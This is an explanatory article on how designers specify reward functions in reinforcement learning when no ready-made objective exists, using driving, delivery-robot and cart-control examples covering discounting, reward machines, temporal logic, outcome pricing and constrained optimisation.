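# Specifying reward functions in reinforcement learning when no objective is given

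## What a reward function does, and what is missing when no objective is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. The score is the sum of the rewards the program receives, one per step. Somebody has to write the rule that produces these rewards, which is called the reward function. Chess has a short rule that gives 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Driving a car or clearing a table has no such ready-made rule, so a designer must construct one or train a model to reproduce people's judgments. This work is called reward design. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that introductory texts give it little attention, although the reward function specifies the problem that the program will solve.

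### Basic terms

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a certain room in an office building. The program that controls the robot is the agent. At each step the agent observes a state (which cell of the floor plan the robot occupies, and whether it has found a door locked) and takes an action, a move to a neighbouring cell. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step based on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, uses a grid of this kind with a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal.

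The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, so the return in the grid is minus the number of steps taken.

Now suppose the robot has two routes. The corridor always takes 6 steps. The shortcut takes 2 steps if a door is open and 12 if it is locked and the robot has to go round, and the door is open half the time. Without discounting, the corridor policy ranks higher, with an expected return of −6 against −7 for the shortcut, the average of −2 and −12. With γ = 0.9, the same rewards rank the shortcut higher, at −4.54 against −4.69, because discounting shrinks the penalties for the late steps of the 12-step trip. The discount factor is therefore part of the task definition, though programmers often treat it as a setting of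 the learning algorithm.

A reward function, together with a discount factor and a distribution over starting states, only ranks policies. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, then policy A ranks above policy B when J(A) > J(B), and the optimal policies rank highest. Knox stresses that this ranking does not depend on learning. It exists before any agent has taken a step, and each change to the reward function may alter it. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the ranking, but adding a constant to every reward may change it if trajectories differ in length. In the grid, adding 2 to the reward for each step makes it +1, so the slowest route ranks first.

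Other fields use different terms for these ideas. Control and planning engineers minimise a cost, which is reward with the sign changed, and utility theorists call the return of a trajectory its utility. Knox and colleagues note that choosing a good reward function is the same problem as choosing a good cost function.

### When the objective is a formula

Sometimes the designer knows the quantity to maximise and can write it down. A route planner minimises the total length of the roads it uses. In *Hands-On Intelligent Agents with OpenAI Gym*, an introductory programming book, the example reward for stock trading is +1 for each dollar gained and −1 for each dollar lost. The best understood case is linear-quadratic control, which means holding a system near a target without using too much effort. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *Linear quadratic regulator*, describe these two aims as "usually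 competing objectives", since a large control input can drive the error to zero fast.

The smallest version has one number for the state and one for the control. Let x be a cart's distance from its target position and u the distance the motor moves it in one step, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The penalty for each step is x² + ρu², where the positive number ρ sets how heavily effort is penalised relative to error. The task is to minimise the undiscounted sum of these penalties over all time.

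Suppose the lowest achievable total cost from position x is Px², for some P still to be found. The best control then minimises the cost of the present step plus the lowest cost from the next position:

x² + ρu² + P(x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Kx, with K = P/(P + ρ). Substituting this control into the expression and setting the result equal to Px² gives P² − P − ρ = 0. This is the one-dimensional form of the Riccati equation, and its positive root is P = (1 + √(1 + 4ρ))/2.

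For ρ = 1, the root is about 1.62 and K is about 0.62. For ρ = 10, the root is about 3.70 and K is about 0.27. If the cart starts 10 units from the target, the first controller moves it 6.2 units in the first step and brings it within 1 unit after three steps. The second moves it 2.7 units in the first step and takes eight steps to get that close. The total costs from that starting point are as follows.

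| Controller | Cost if ρ = 1 | Cost if ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| K ≈ 0.62 | 162 | 564 |
| K ≈ 0.27 | 230 | 370 |

Each controller is optimal for one value of ρ and clearly worse than the other controller for the other value. The mathematics gives no basis for choosing between the columns. Lall's *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator* states the general problem with the weights on state and input already given, which is the usual starting point. In practice, an engineer picks ρ to get a desired behavior, such as how quickly the cart should settle or how hard the motor may work. So even though the solution is exact, it depends on the engineer's judgment.

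A closed-form objective is different from a closed-form solution. Linear-quadratic control has both. The shortest-path problem has a simple objective but no formula for the answer, though standard algorithms find it exactly. Trading profit is also easy to write down, but the best trading policy depends on price movements that nobody can predict well, so it can't be computed exactly. Chess is similar, because the scoring rule is simple but perfect play is too hard to compute. Reinforcement learning was made for problems like trading and chess, where the objective is known but the solution isn't. A better algorithm helps with these problems, but it doesn't help a designer who cannot write the objective.

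### When the outcome is measurable but gives too little feedback

A camera or a force sensor can usually determine whether a robot grasped a cup, and people would agree on the answer. The success rate over many attempts is therefore a good task metric, the measure by which people judge the trained policy. But a reward based only on success makes a poor training signal. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) writes this reward as 1 when the state accomplishes the goal and 0 otherwise, and describes it as extremely sparse because the agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal.

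A reward given only for lifting the cup provides little information early in training. An untrained arm moves more or less at random. If it lifts the cup once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts will all score zero. A policy that knocks the cup over then gets the same return as one that closes its fingers a centimetre too early, so the algorithm has no evidence for moving towards one rather than the other. The reward ranks the best policies correctly, but it gives almost the same score to all the policies an untrained arm is likely to try.

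Designers respond by writing a denser reward, such as the negative of the distance between the hand and the cup, which changes a little with every movement. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, hold that in low-level robot control the task's own metric is normally too sparse to drive learning, and that a denser reward takes expert effort to design. The dense reward is only a proxy for the task, so a policy could in principle score well by keeping the hand near the cup without ever holding it. Measuring the success rate would still reveal this failure.

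### When there is no agreed measure

In driving, everyone can name some of the things that matter, such as progress, collisions, the law and passenger comfort, but a reward function needs a single number for a whole trip. Somebody would have to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a given reduction in the chance of hitting a cyclist. Knox and colleagues add that the answer depends on whom one asks. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents have different interests, and the weight each deserves may vary by region or by how the same car is used.

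They also looked for a way to judge whether one proposed measure is better than another, and by how much. They found no research on how to quantify how well such a measure fits the interests of the people affected, and no written account of common practice. They report anecdotally that designers train a policy on a candidate reward, watch what it does, and consider whether the reward might have caused anything they dislike. These designers are in a much weaker position than the engineer with the cup, because they have no separate score to consult. If a driving policy earns a high return but brakes sharply at every junction, two competent observers may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

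Driving also has sparse feedback. Much of a trip's value depends on whether the car arrives, which may be an hour after the decisions that mattered. A designer therefore has to measure good driving and also make up for the sparse feedback, and may not be sure which of these a new reward term is meant to do. For example, a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane could be an attempt to measure good driving or a hint about how to achieve it.

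### Two views of what reward is for

Whether that ambiguity matters depends on what one thinks a reward function is. On one view, it defines the task. The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence (Russell and Norvig) and reinforcement learning (Sutton and Barto) give nearly the same advice, which Knox and colleagues shorten to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A chess program should earn reward for winning and none for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose. Knowledge about how to play belongs in the policy the agent starts with or in its initial estimates of how good each state is.

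A designer should therefore not alter the reward to help a struggling learner. Knox illustrates the risk with the grid. If the designer gives 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for any other move, the best policies are the same as before, provided that the designer knows which moves lead to the goal. If the goal changes position, or the designer has misread the map, this reward penalises the right behaviour. A reward of −1 for every step still works in both cases, because it does not depend on the route.

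The other view treats reward as a training tool, judged by the policy it produces. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) starts from evolution, which gave animals rewards for food, play and exploration, which tended to produce descendants, rather than pleasure in proportion to their number of descendants. The paper separates a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole history, from the reward function the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that yields the highest expected fitness for a given agent and range of environments.

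Their main experiment puts an agent in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent is not hungry. Water doesn't add to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving some value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps. Many of these rewards produced more eating than the best reward based on eating alone, and all of those penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent at the water when it should have been eating.

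Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that rewarding something other than the objective can serve the objective better because of the agent's limitations. One of their test worlds has three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one, and the designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position it has to look 8 steps ahead to find the worm, and an agent that looks only 3 steps ahead will often find no reward in its plan and move at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently from its current position, which made it search the corridors systematically. The bonus helped agents that planned an intermediate number of steps ahead, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It gave no advantage to agents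 that already looked 8 steps ahead.

In a second version, the agent could plan without limit but could not see the worm from a distance. When trained on the designer's own objective, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for an agent acting at random. With the best modified reward it ate 0.0745, compared with 0.115 for an agent with a proper memory of where it had looked. That reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating. These are toy worlds, and the researchers found the good rewards by running many simulations in them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that the agent's reward must always equal the designer's objective.

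Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, turn this view into an optimisation problem, in which the designer's objective stays fixed and the agent's reward is free to vary. Li and colleagues give a compact modern statement. Let A be a learning algorithm that takes a reward function R and returns a trained policy, and let F be the task metric. The reward design problem is to find

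R* = argmax F(A(R))

over all the reward functions under consideration. There is no formula for F(A(R)). To evaluate one candidate, the designer has to train a policy on it and measure the result, which takes hours for a typical robotics task, and researchers now use language models to propose the candidates. The answer also depends on A. A reward that is best for one algorithm and one length of training need not be best for another, which is the chief complaint of those who hold that reward should state the task.

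Both views require a function F that measures the outcome. Knox and colleagues accept extra reward as a training aid, as long as the designer writes it separately from the true reward and reports both. Sorg and colleagues also separate the designer's objective from the agent's reward, and they conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the objective. For the cup, F is the success rate, so the search for R can begin, but nobody has agreed on F for driving. A designer can use a convenient substitute, such as distance travelled without a collision, but the search will then return whichever reward is best for the substitute.

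## Choosing which outcomes to reward

A designer who has no ready-made objective can start by listing the people a task affects and the outcomes that matter to them, and then define a measurement for each outcome. Knox and colleagues list the following outcomes for driving:

- progress to the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel consumption
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
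- effects on the world outside the car, including other road users, the body that maintains the roads, pollution and the climate

How much each person's interests count may vary by region and kind of service, so a designer may need several reward functions, or one that takes both as inputs.

Official measures cover little of this list. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required reports of miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes control. This measure combines distance with a count of one undesirable event and does not account for how difficult the roads were. It also depends on the safety driver, since one who takes over at the first sign of trouble will lower the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision.

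Knox suggests starting with the simplest set of outcomes that separates success from failure, then finding a per-step measurement for each outcome that adds up to its value over the whole trajectory. The grid's reward of −1 per step already does this for time, and fuel is just as easy to measure. Progress, obeying the law and passenger experience are much harder to measure this way.

### Three outcomes that are hard to measure

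Let d(t) be the length of the route that remains at step t. The obvious measurement of progress is the share of the route that the car covers in each step:

(d(t − 1) − d(t)) / d(0)

These shares add up to 1 over a completed trip, so a car that always stops exactly halfway averages 0.5. A car that completes half of its trips and never sets out on the rest also averages 0.5. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer a ride-sharing service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them halfway to their destination.

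A reward for arrival alone would separate the two cars, at 0 and 0.5, but it would treat a drop-off one street short of the destination like a drop-off on a motorway. The designer needs a value v(x) for ending the trip after a fraction x of the route. Knox and colleagues suspect that this value is usually lowest far from both the start and the destination. If v(0) = 0, v(½) = −0.5 and v(1) = 1, the car that stops halfway scores −0.5 and the other averages 0.5. The reward for each step is the change in v during that step, and without discounting these changes add up to the value of the final position.

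The arithmetic is simple given v, but v depends on the passenger's plans. A person going to a drug store for urgent medication loses far more from an early drop-off than a person going for a snack. The car is unlikely to have this information, though passengers could tell the service when arriving is very important to them.

To account for the law, a designer could add up the penalties the car incurs, including fines, hours lost to police and courts, and perhaps time in prison. There is no obvious rate for converting one into another. The total would also leave out the harm an offence does to other people, and it would be zero for any offence nobody noticed. The designer would also need the traffic laws and penalties of every region in a form a program can use.

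Passenger experience is the least well defined of the three. Braking late can frighten a passenger even when the car is never in danger, and collision records will not show it. The designer could ask for a rating after each ride, but people's reports are biased and frequent surveys are a nuisance. Repeat use reflects behaviour rather than opinion, but it also depends on price and waiting time, and it can only be measured long after the ride. Sensors can record acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at every step, and high values tend to make a ride unpleasant, but a smooth ride can still frighten a passenger if the car passes too close to a lorry. Knox and colleagues are confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward, but they leave open what to measure.

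### Omitted outcomes and outcomes counted twice

An outcome that the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward, so training will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in a measured outcome. For a driving task, if the reward counts progress and time but not comfort, and harsh acceleration saves one second at each junction, the best policy accelerates harshly at every junction.

The direct remedy is to add the missing outcome to the reward function. When the full list of outcomes is too long to write, Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing the agent's overall impact on its environment. Knox and colleagues caution that such a penalty shares some of the problems of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra reward to guide learning.

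The opposite mistake is to count one outcome twice. If a reward function penalizes collisions for all the damage they cause and also penalizes the car's repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. In the invented example below, a car whose brakes have failed can hit a concrete wall or scrape a parked car.

| Action | Damage to own car | Damage to other property | Actual total | Total with own damage counted twice |
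|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the wall | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Scrape the parked car | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 | 5,500 |

Hitting the wall does less damage overall, but the double count makes scraping the parked car rank higher. The designer can't just delete one of the penalties, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and other people's property, and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears out the car. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car, and then counting repairs only once.

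### When a sum of rewards can express a goal

Even with a good measurement for every outcome, a sum of rewards might not be able to rank policies the way people would. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that it always can, because any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

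They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, people always weakly prefer the distribution of histories it produces. The discount factor may vary from step to step. Given these assumptions, a suitable reward function exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of them come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

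- **Completeness:** for any two distributions A and B, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third distribution C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

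These four guarantee that each history h has a utility u(h) whose expected value reproduces the preferences. They also give a kind of reward, since the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings, as with v(x) above. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, whereas an ordinary reward function R(s, a, s′) is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

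The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. Take two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

An earlier step can therefore make later events matter less, but it cannot reverse a preference between them. The theorem also applies when a designer holds the preferences, observes more than the agent does, and supplies the reward from outside.

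Some stated goals for driving violate these axioms. If a group cannot say how a minute's delay compares with a small risk to a cyclist, its preferences are incomplete, which is different from judging the two equally bad. The rule that no time saved justifies any added risk of collision violates continuity, and taken literally it also ranks staying parked above driving, because driving always adds some risk.

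A goal that limits an average can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi firm wants the shortest average trip, provided that its cars commit no more than 0.1 traffic offences per trip on average. Policy A takes 30 minutes per trip and commits no offences. Policy B takes 20 minutes and commits 0.2 offences per trip, which exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers A to B. But if the firm uses A on half its trips and B on the other half, the average trip takes 25 minutes and the average number of offences is 0.1, which meets the limit. The firm therefore prefers this mixture to A alone, which independence rules out for a firm that prefers A to B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can fall outside their definition of a goal.

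The fault may lie in the goal or in the axiom. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) raise that question in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* but do not settle it. The firm's rule is hard to dismiss as unreasonable because it is a common form of regulation. Such cases are not rare. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. They find that a single Markov reward cannot express most tasks in each class.

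### A small task with no reward function

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approach the same question by first fixing the environment and its states. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, and prove that each definition allows some tasks that no Markov reward function can express. The shorter version, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, gives the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

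A delivery robot in a corridor shows why this fails. The robot meets two people, one after the other, and may pass each on the left or the right. The designer wants it to pass both on the same side so that people can predict its movements. Left-left and right-right are therefore acceptable, but left-right and right-left aren't. The state records which person is ahead, but not which side the robot took before.

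Let the rewards for passing the first person be a on the left and b on the right, and let those for the second be c and d. The four returns are:

| | Second person on the left | Second person on the right |
|---|---|---|
| First person on the left | a + c | a + d |
| First person on the right | b + c | b + d |

The two acceptable policies have returns a + c and b + d, and the two unacceptable ones have returns a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies c and d by γ, which doesn't change the argument. The task breaks the fifth axiom because passing the second person on the left is better after passing the first on the left and worse after passing the first on the right.

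Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their method is a linear program that finds a reward function if one exists and otherwise determines that none does. It needs a finite environment and an explicitly stated task, so it is more useful for understanding the problem than for designing a reward for driving.

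### Adding memory with a reward machine

A reward function can express the corridor task if the state also records which side the robot took the first time. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for passing the second person on the same side and 0 otherwise.

A risk-averse agent may also need memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if its state records the first reward.

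Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a systematic way to add such memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which means a fixed set of states joined by arrows, that runs alongside the environment. In their main example, a robot in an office must fetch coffee and then deliver it to a certain room without stepping on any decorations. The robot's own state is its location. Entering the room is therefore the same step whether or not it has the coffee, and no function R(s, a, s′) can pay for one case and not the other. The reward machine for this errand has two working states:

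```
          coffee: 0              office: 1
  [u0] ---------------> [u1] ---------------> [done]
    |                     |
    | decoration: 0       | decoration: 0
    v                     v
 [failed]              [failed]
```

Each arrow shows an event and its reward. The machine starts in u0 and moves to u1 when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot enters the office while the machine is in u0, nothing happens. If the machine is in u1, the robot earns a reward of 1 and the run ends. The policy chooses an action based on the pair (s, u), where s is the robot's location and u is the machine's state. The reward depends only on the latest step between such pairs, so it is Markov again and standard algorithms apply.

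A learning program can also read the machine. After each movement, it can work out what that movement would have earned in every other machine state and learn from all of these cases at once. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that in three simulated environments this method greatly outperformed ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action.

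Somebody still has to write the labelling function, which turns each step into events such as "coffee" or "decoration". On a real robot, this means building detectors. A reward machine therefore doesn't help with passenger experience until somebody decides what counts as a bad moment and how to detect it.

### Writing the task in temporal logic

Drawing an automaton by hand becomes tedious for longer tasks. Camacho and colleagues let the designer write a formula instead and translate it by program. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The core of the coffee errand is:

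□¬decoration ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office)

This means that the robot never steps on a decoration, and that it eventually reaches the coffee and later the office. The full formula has another clause that prevents a second reward for the same delivery. A traffic rule can be written in the same form, such as □(red light → ¬cross the line).

The program turns each formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, and gives a reward when the automaton accepts a run. Several formulas, each with its own reward, combine into one reward machine that outputs the sum of the rewards. The machine may need as many states as the product of the automata's state counts, so three automata with four states each can produce a machine with 64 states. A single long formula can also produce a very large automaton in the worst case, though Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools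 work well in practice.

### What these languages cannot express

A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so Subramani and colleagues point out that temporal logic alone cannot rank three different outcomes. If three routes take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, one formula can separate trips under 35 minutes from the rest, but it cannot put all three in order. Attaching rewards to several formulas solves this problem and produces a reward machine.

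Temporal logic can express some goals that a reward machine can't. For example, the formula □¬crash is true only if a car never crashes. If the car drives forever with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at every step, it will almost surely crash eventually, so the formula's expected value is 0, whereas it would be 1 if the chance were exactly zero. With a reward machine and a discount factor below 1, a tiny change in the policy can change the expected return only slightly. This smaller sensitivity is probably an advantage for most designers, since no real car has a crash risk of exactly zero.

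Reward machines also have a fixed amount of memory, so they can count only up to a limit that the designer sets in advance. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a list from which the machine reads and removes the latest entry first. This allows for tasks such as delivering any number of parcels, or finding a treasure in a maze and returning by the same route. For the maze, the machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and checks the moves off in reverse on the way out.

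More memory makes learning harder, because the policy has to cover every combination of location and memory. With four directions, 20 moves can fill the stack in 4²⁰ ways, or about a trillion. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that depend only on the top few entries. In the maze the top entry is enough, since it determines the next move back, but other tasks may need more.

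Even a reward function that takes the whole trip into account cannot express the taxi firm's limit on offences, because the limit applies to the average over all trips. Subramani and colleagues prove, similarly, that no score attached to single trajectories can express the goal of reaching some probability of success while being indifferent to anything above it. They compared 17 ways of stating objectives and found none that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. The firm could use a specialised algorithm for constrained problems. To keep an ordinary reward function, it would have to replace the limit with a penalty for each offence, and somebody would have to decide the size of the penalty.

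## Weighting outcomes and setting the end of an episode

Suppose the taxi firm replaces its limit on offences with a penalty of w per offence, added to a penalty of 1 per minute of travel. Policy A, with 30 minutes and no offences per trip, has a total penalty of 30. Policy B, with 20 minutes and 0.2 offences, has a total penalty of 20 + 0.2w. The two are equal at w = 50, so B ranks first if w is smaller and A ranks first if it is larger. A firm that picks w = 40 implicitly treats an offence as being as bad as 40 minutes of delay.

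### Weights as exchange rates

Most driving rewards have this form, a weighted sum of measured outcomes:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r measures one outcome during a step, and its weight w sets how much one unit of that outcome counts. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change how policies rank, so only the ratios between weights matter. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two outcomes, like the 40 minutes per offence.

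Designers seldom choose weights by asking how much of one outcome they would give up for another. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up terms for car following, traffic rules, speed and collisions, with weights from "empirical fine-tuning" and a collision penalty large enough to dominate the rest. Whether a penalty dominates depends on how much the other rewards add up to over time. At ten steps a second, a speed reward of 1 per step offsets a collision penalty of 100 in ten seconds. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes collision penalties that designers set by hand, some of which rise with the speed of impact. It adds that the safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF contain no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward.

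A sum may also be the wrong form for a reward function. Knox and colleagues give the example of a task that counts as a success only if the car reaches its destination without a collision. Suppose the reward function adds *a* for arriving and subtracts *b* for a collision. A car that crashes and never arrives should score the same as one that never sets out, so *b* must be 0. But then a car that crashes and still arrives scores a full success. The driving method CaRL avoids this problem by multiplying terms instead of adding them. Ending the episode at the first collision also avoids it, because a car that has crashed can then no longer arrive.

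### Deriving a collision penalty from an acceptable risk

Knox illustrates the problem of choosing a penalty with three outcomes: +10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The order is right. But a policy that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

which beats staying parked. Few people would get into a car that crashes on every tenth trip.

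The indifference point shows how much risk a reward function accepts. It is the success probability p at which the gamble of driving is worth exactly as much as the safe alternative:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of each trajectory. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

which is 50/60, or 5/6, in the example. This reward function favours driving as soon as more than five trips in six succeed.

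A distance is easier to judge than a probability. At the indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues assume that the crash happens halfway along the route, which adds half a trip, so for a route of length L:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

With p = 5/6 and a 10 km route this is 5.5 × 10, or 55 km per collision.

The designer can also calculate the crash penalty from the collision rate that the people affected will accept. If they will accept one collision per 500,000 km, p/(1 − p) must be 50,000 − 0.5 = 49,999.5 on a 10 km route. With rewards of 0 for parking and 10 for arriving, indifference between driving and parking requires a crash reward of −10 × 49,999.5 = −499,995. This is about ten thousand times the −50 that put the outcomes in the right order.

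Someone still has to choose the acceptable accident rate. Knox and colleagues take rough bounds from accident statistics, because American law allows 16-year-olds to drive but not drunk people. None of the nine published reward functions they could test set a safety standard as high as that of a drunk teenager.

The result also depends on the length of the trip. If a 1 km trip earns the same 10 for arriving, a penalty of −500,000 implies accepting one collision per 50,000 km, a tenth of the intended distance. A designer who wants one standard for all trips must scale the arrival reward with distance. A fixed reward may still be right if a short trip to hospital matters as much as a long one.

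The same crash penalty also determines how much delay the car should accept for safety. If the penalty for a minute's delay is 0.1, the car should accept the delay whenever it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about one in 5 million. At one collision per 500,000 km, the risk on a 10 km trip is one in 50,000, so the car should accept a minute's delay to reduce that risk by 1%. If that seems too cautious or too hasty, either the delay penalty or the acceptable collision rate is wrong.

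A penalty this large may stop the agent from learning to drive. A beginner that crashes on one trip in 20 has an expected return of about −25,000, compared with 0 for staying parked, so the algorithm may correctly learn to stay parked. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues say, the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is a temporary training aid and does not replace the large one in the definition of the task.

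### Putting a price on each outcome

If every outcome has a value in money, the designer can add up the values without choosing weights. For driving, Knox and colleagues propose a reward equal to the change in expected net profit for everybody the trip affects, with non-financial outcomes priced based on what people would pay for them. They knew of no driving system that used such a reward.

Many of the prices needed to weight outcomes already exist. The main one is the value of a statistical life, which governments use to compare the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it prevents. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This is a price for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of death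 by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and would lose 30 seconds by waiting for a wider stretch of road. At an assumed $20 per hour for the passenger's time, the wait costs about 17 cents. If overtaking now adds a one in 50 million chance of killing the cyclist, that risk costs 28 cents and the car should wait. If the added chance is one in 100 million, the risk costs 14 cents and the car should overtake. Because the comparison is explicit, a regulator can dispute the $20 or the risk estimate more easily than a weight that came from fine-tuning.

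Setting these prices also involves judgments. The department adjusts its figure for inflation and real incomes, so a reward function with a fixed price goes out of date. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen since. Because it follows income, a city that used local incomes would make its cars take more risks with poorer people's lives. Using one national figure avoids this, but it is a political choice, and the figure then doesn't measure what each person would pay.

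Assigning monetary costs makes it simple to resolve a conflict between obeying a traffic rule and avoiding a collision. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a car that meets an obstacle too close to stop for. It can hit the obstacle or swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. If crossing the line costs $200 and the collision costs $5,000, the car crosses. But if time is valued at $20 per hour, the car will also cross the line when there is no obstacle, as long as that saves more than ten hours. With any weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can make breaking a rule worthwhile.

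### Limits on the amount of harm

A designer who dislikes pricing collisions can limit them instead. In a constrained formulation, one function measures reward and another measures harm, called cost. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit κ:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ κ

The usual solution method turns the limit back into a penalty and lets the program find its size. The program maximises

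J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − κ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training it updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − κ))

The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

For the taxi firm, κ is 0.1 offences per trip. If λ starts at 40 and η is 200, policy B has a penalised time of 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 minutes, less than A's 30, so the program picks B. B commits 0.2 offences per trip, 0.1 above κ, which raises λ by 200 × 0.1 to 60. B's penalised time is now 32 minutes, so the program picks A, which commits no offences and brings λ back to 40. λ keeps alternating around 50, the value at which the two policies have the same penalised time. On average, trips take 25 minutes with 0.1 offences, which is the mixture the firm wanted. No fixed penalty would select only that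 mixture, and the run would end with either A or B as its final policy, so the firm would have to keep alternating between them.

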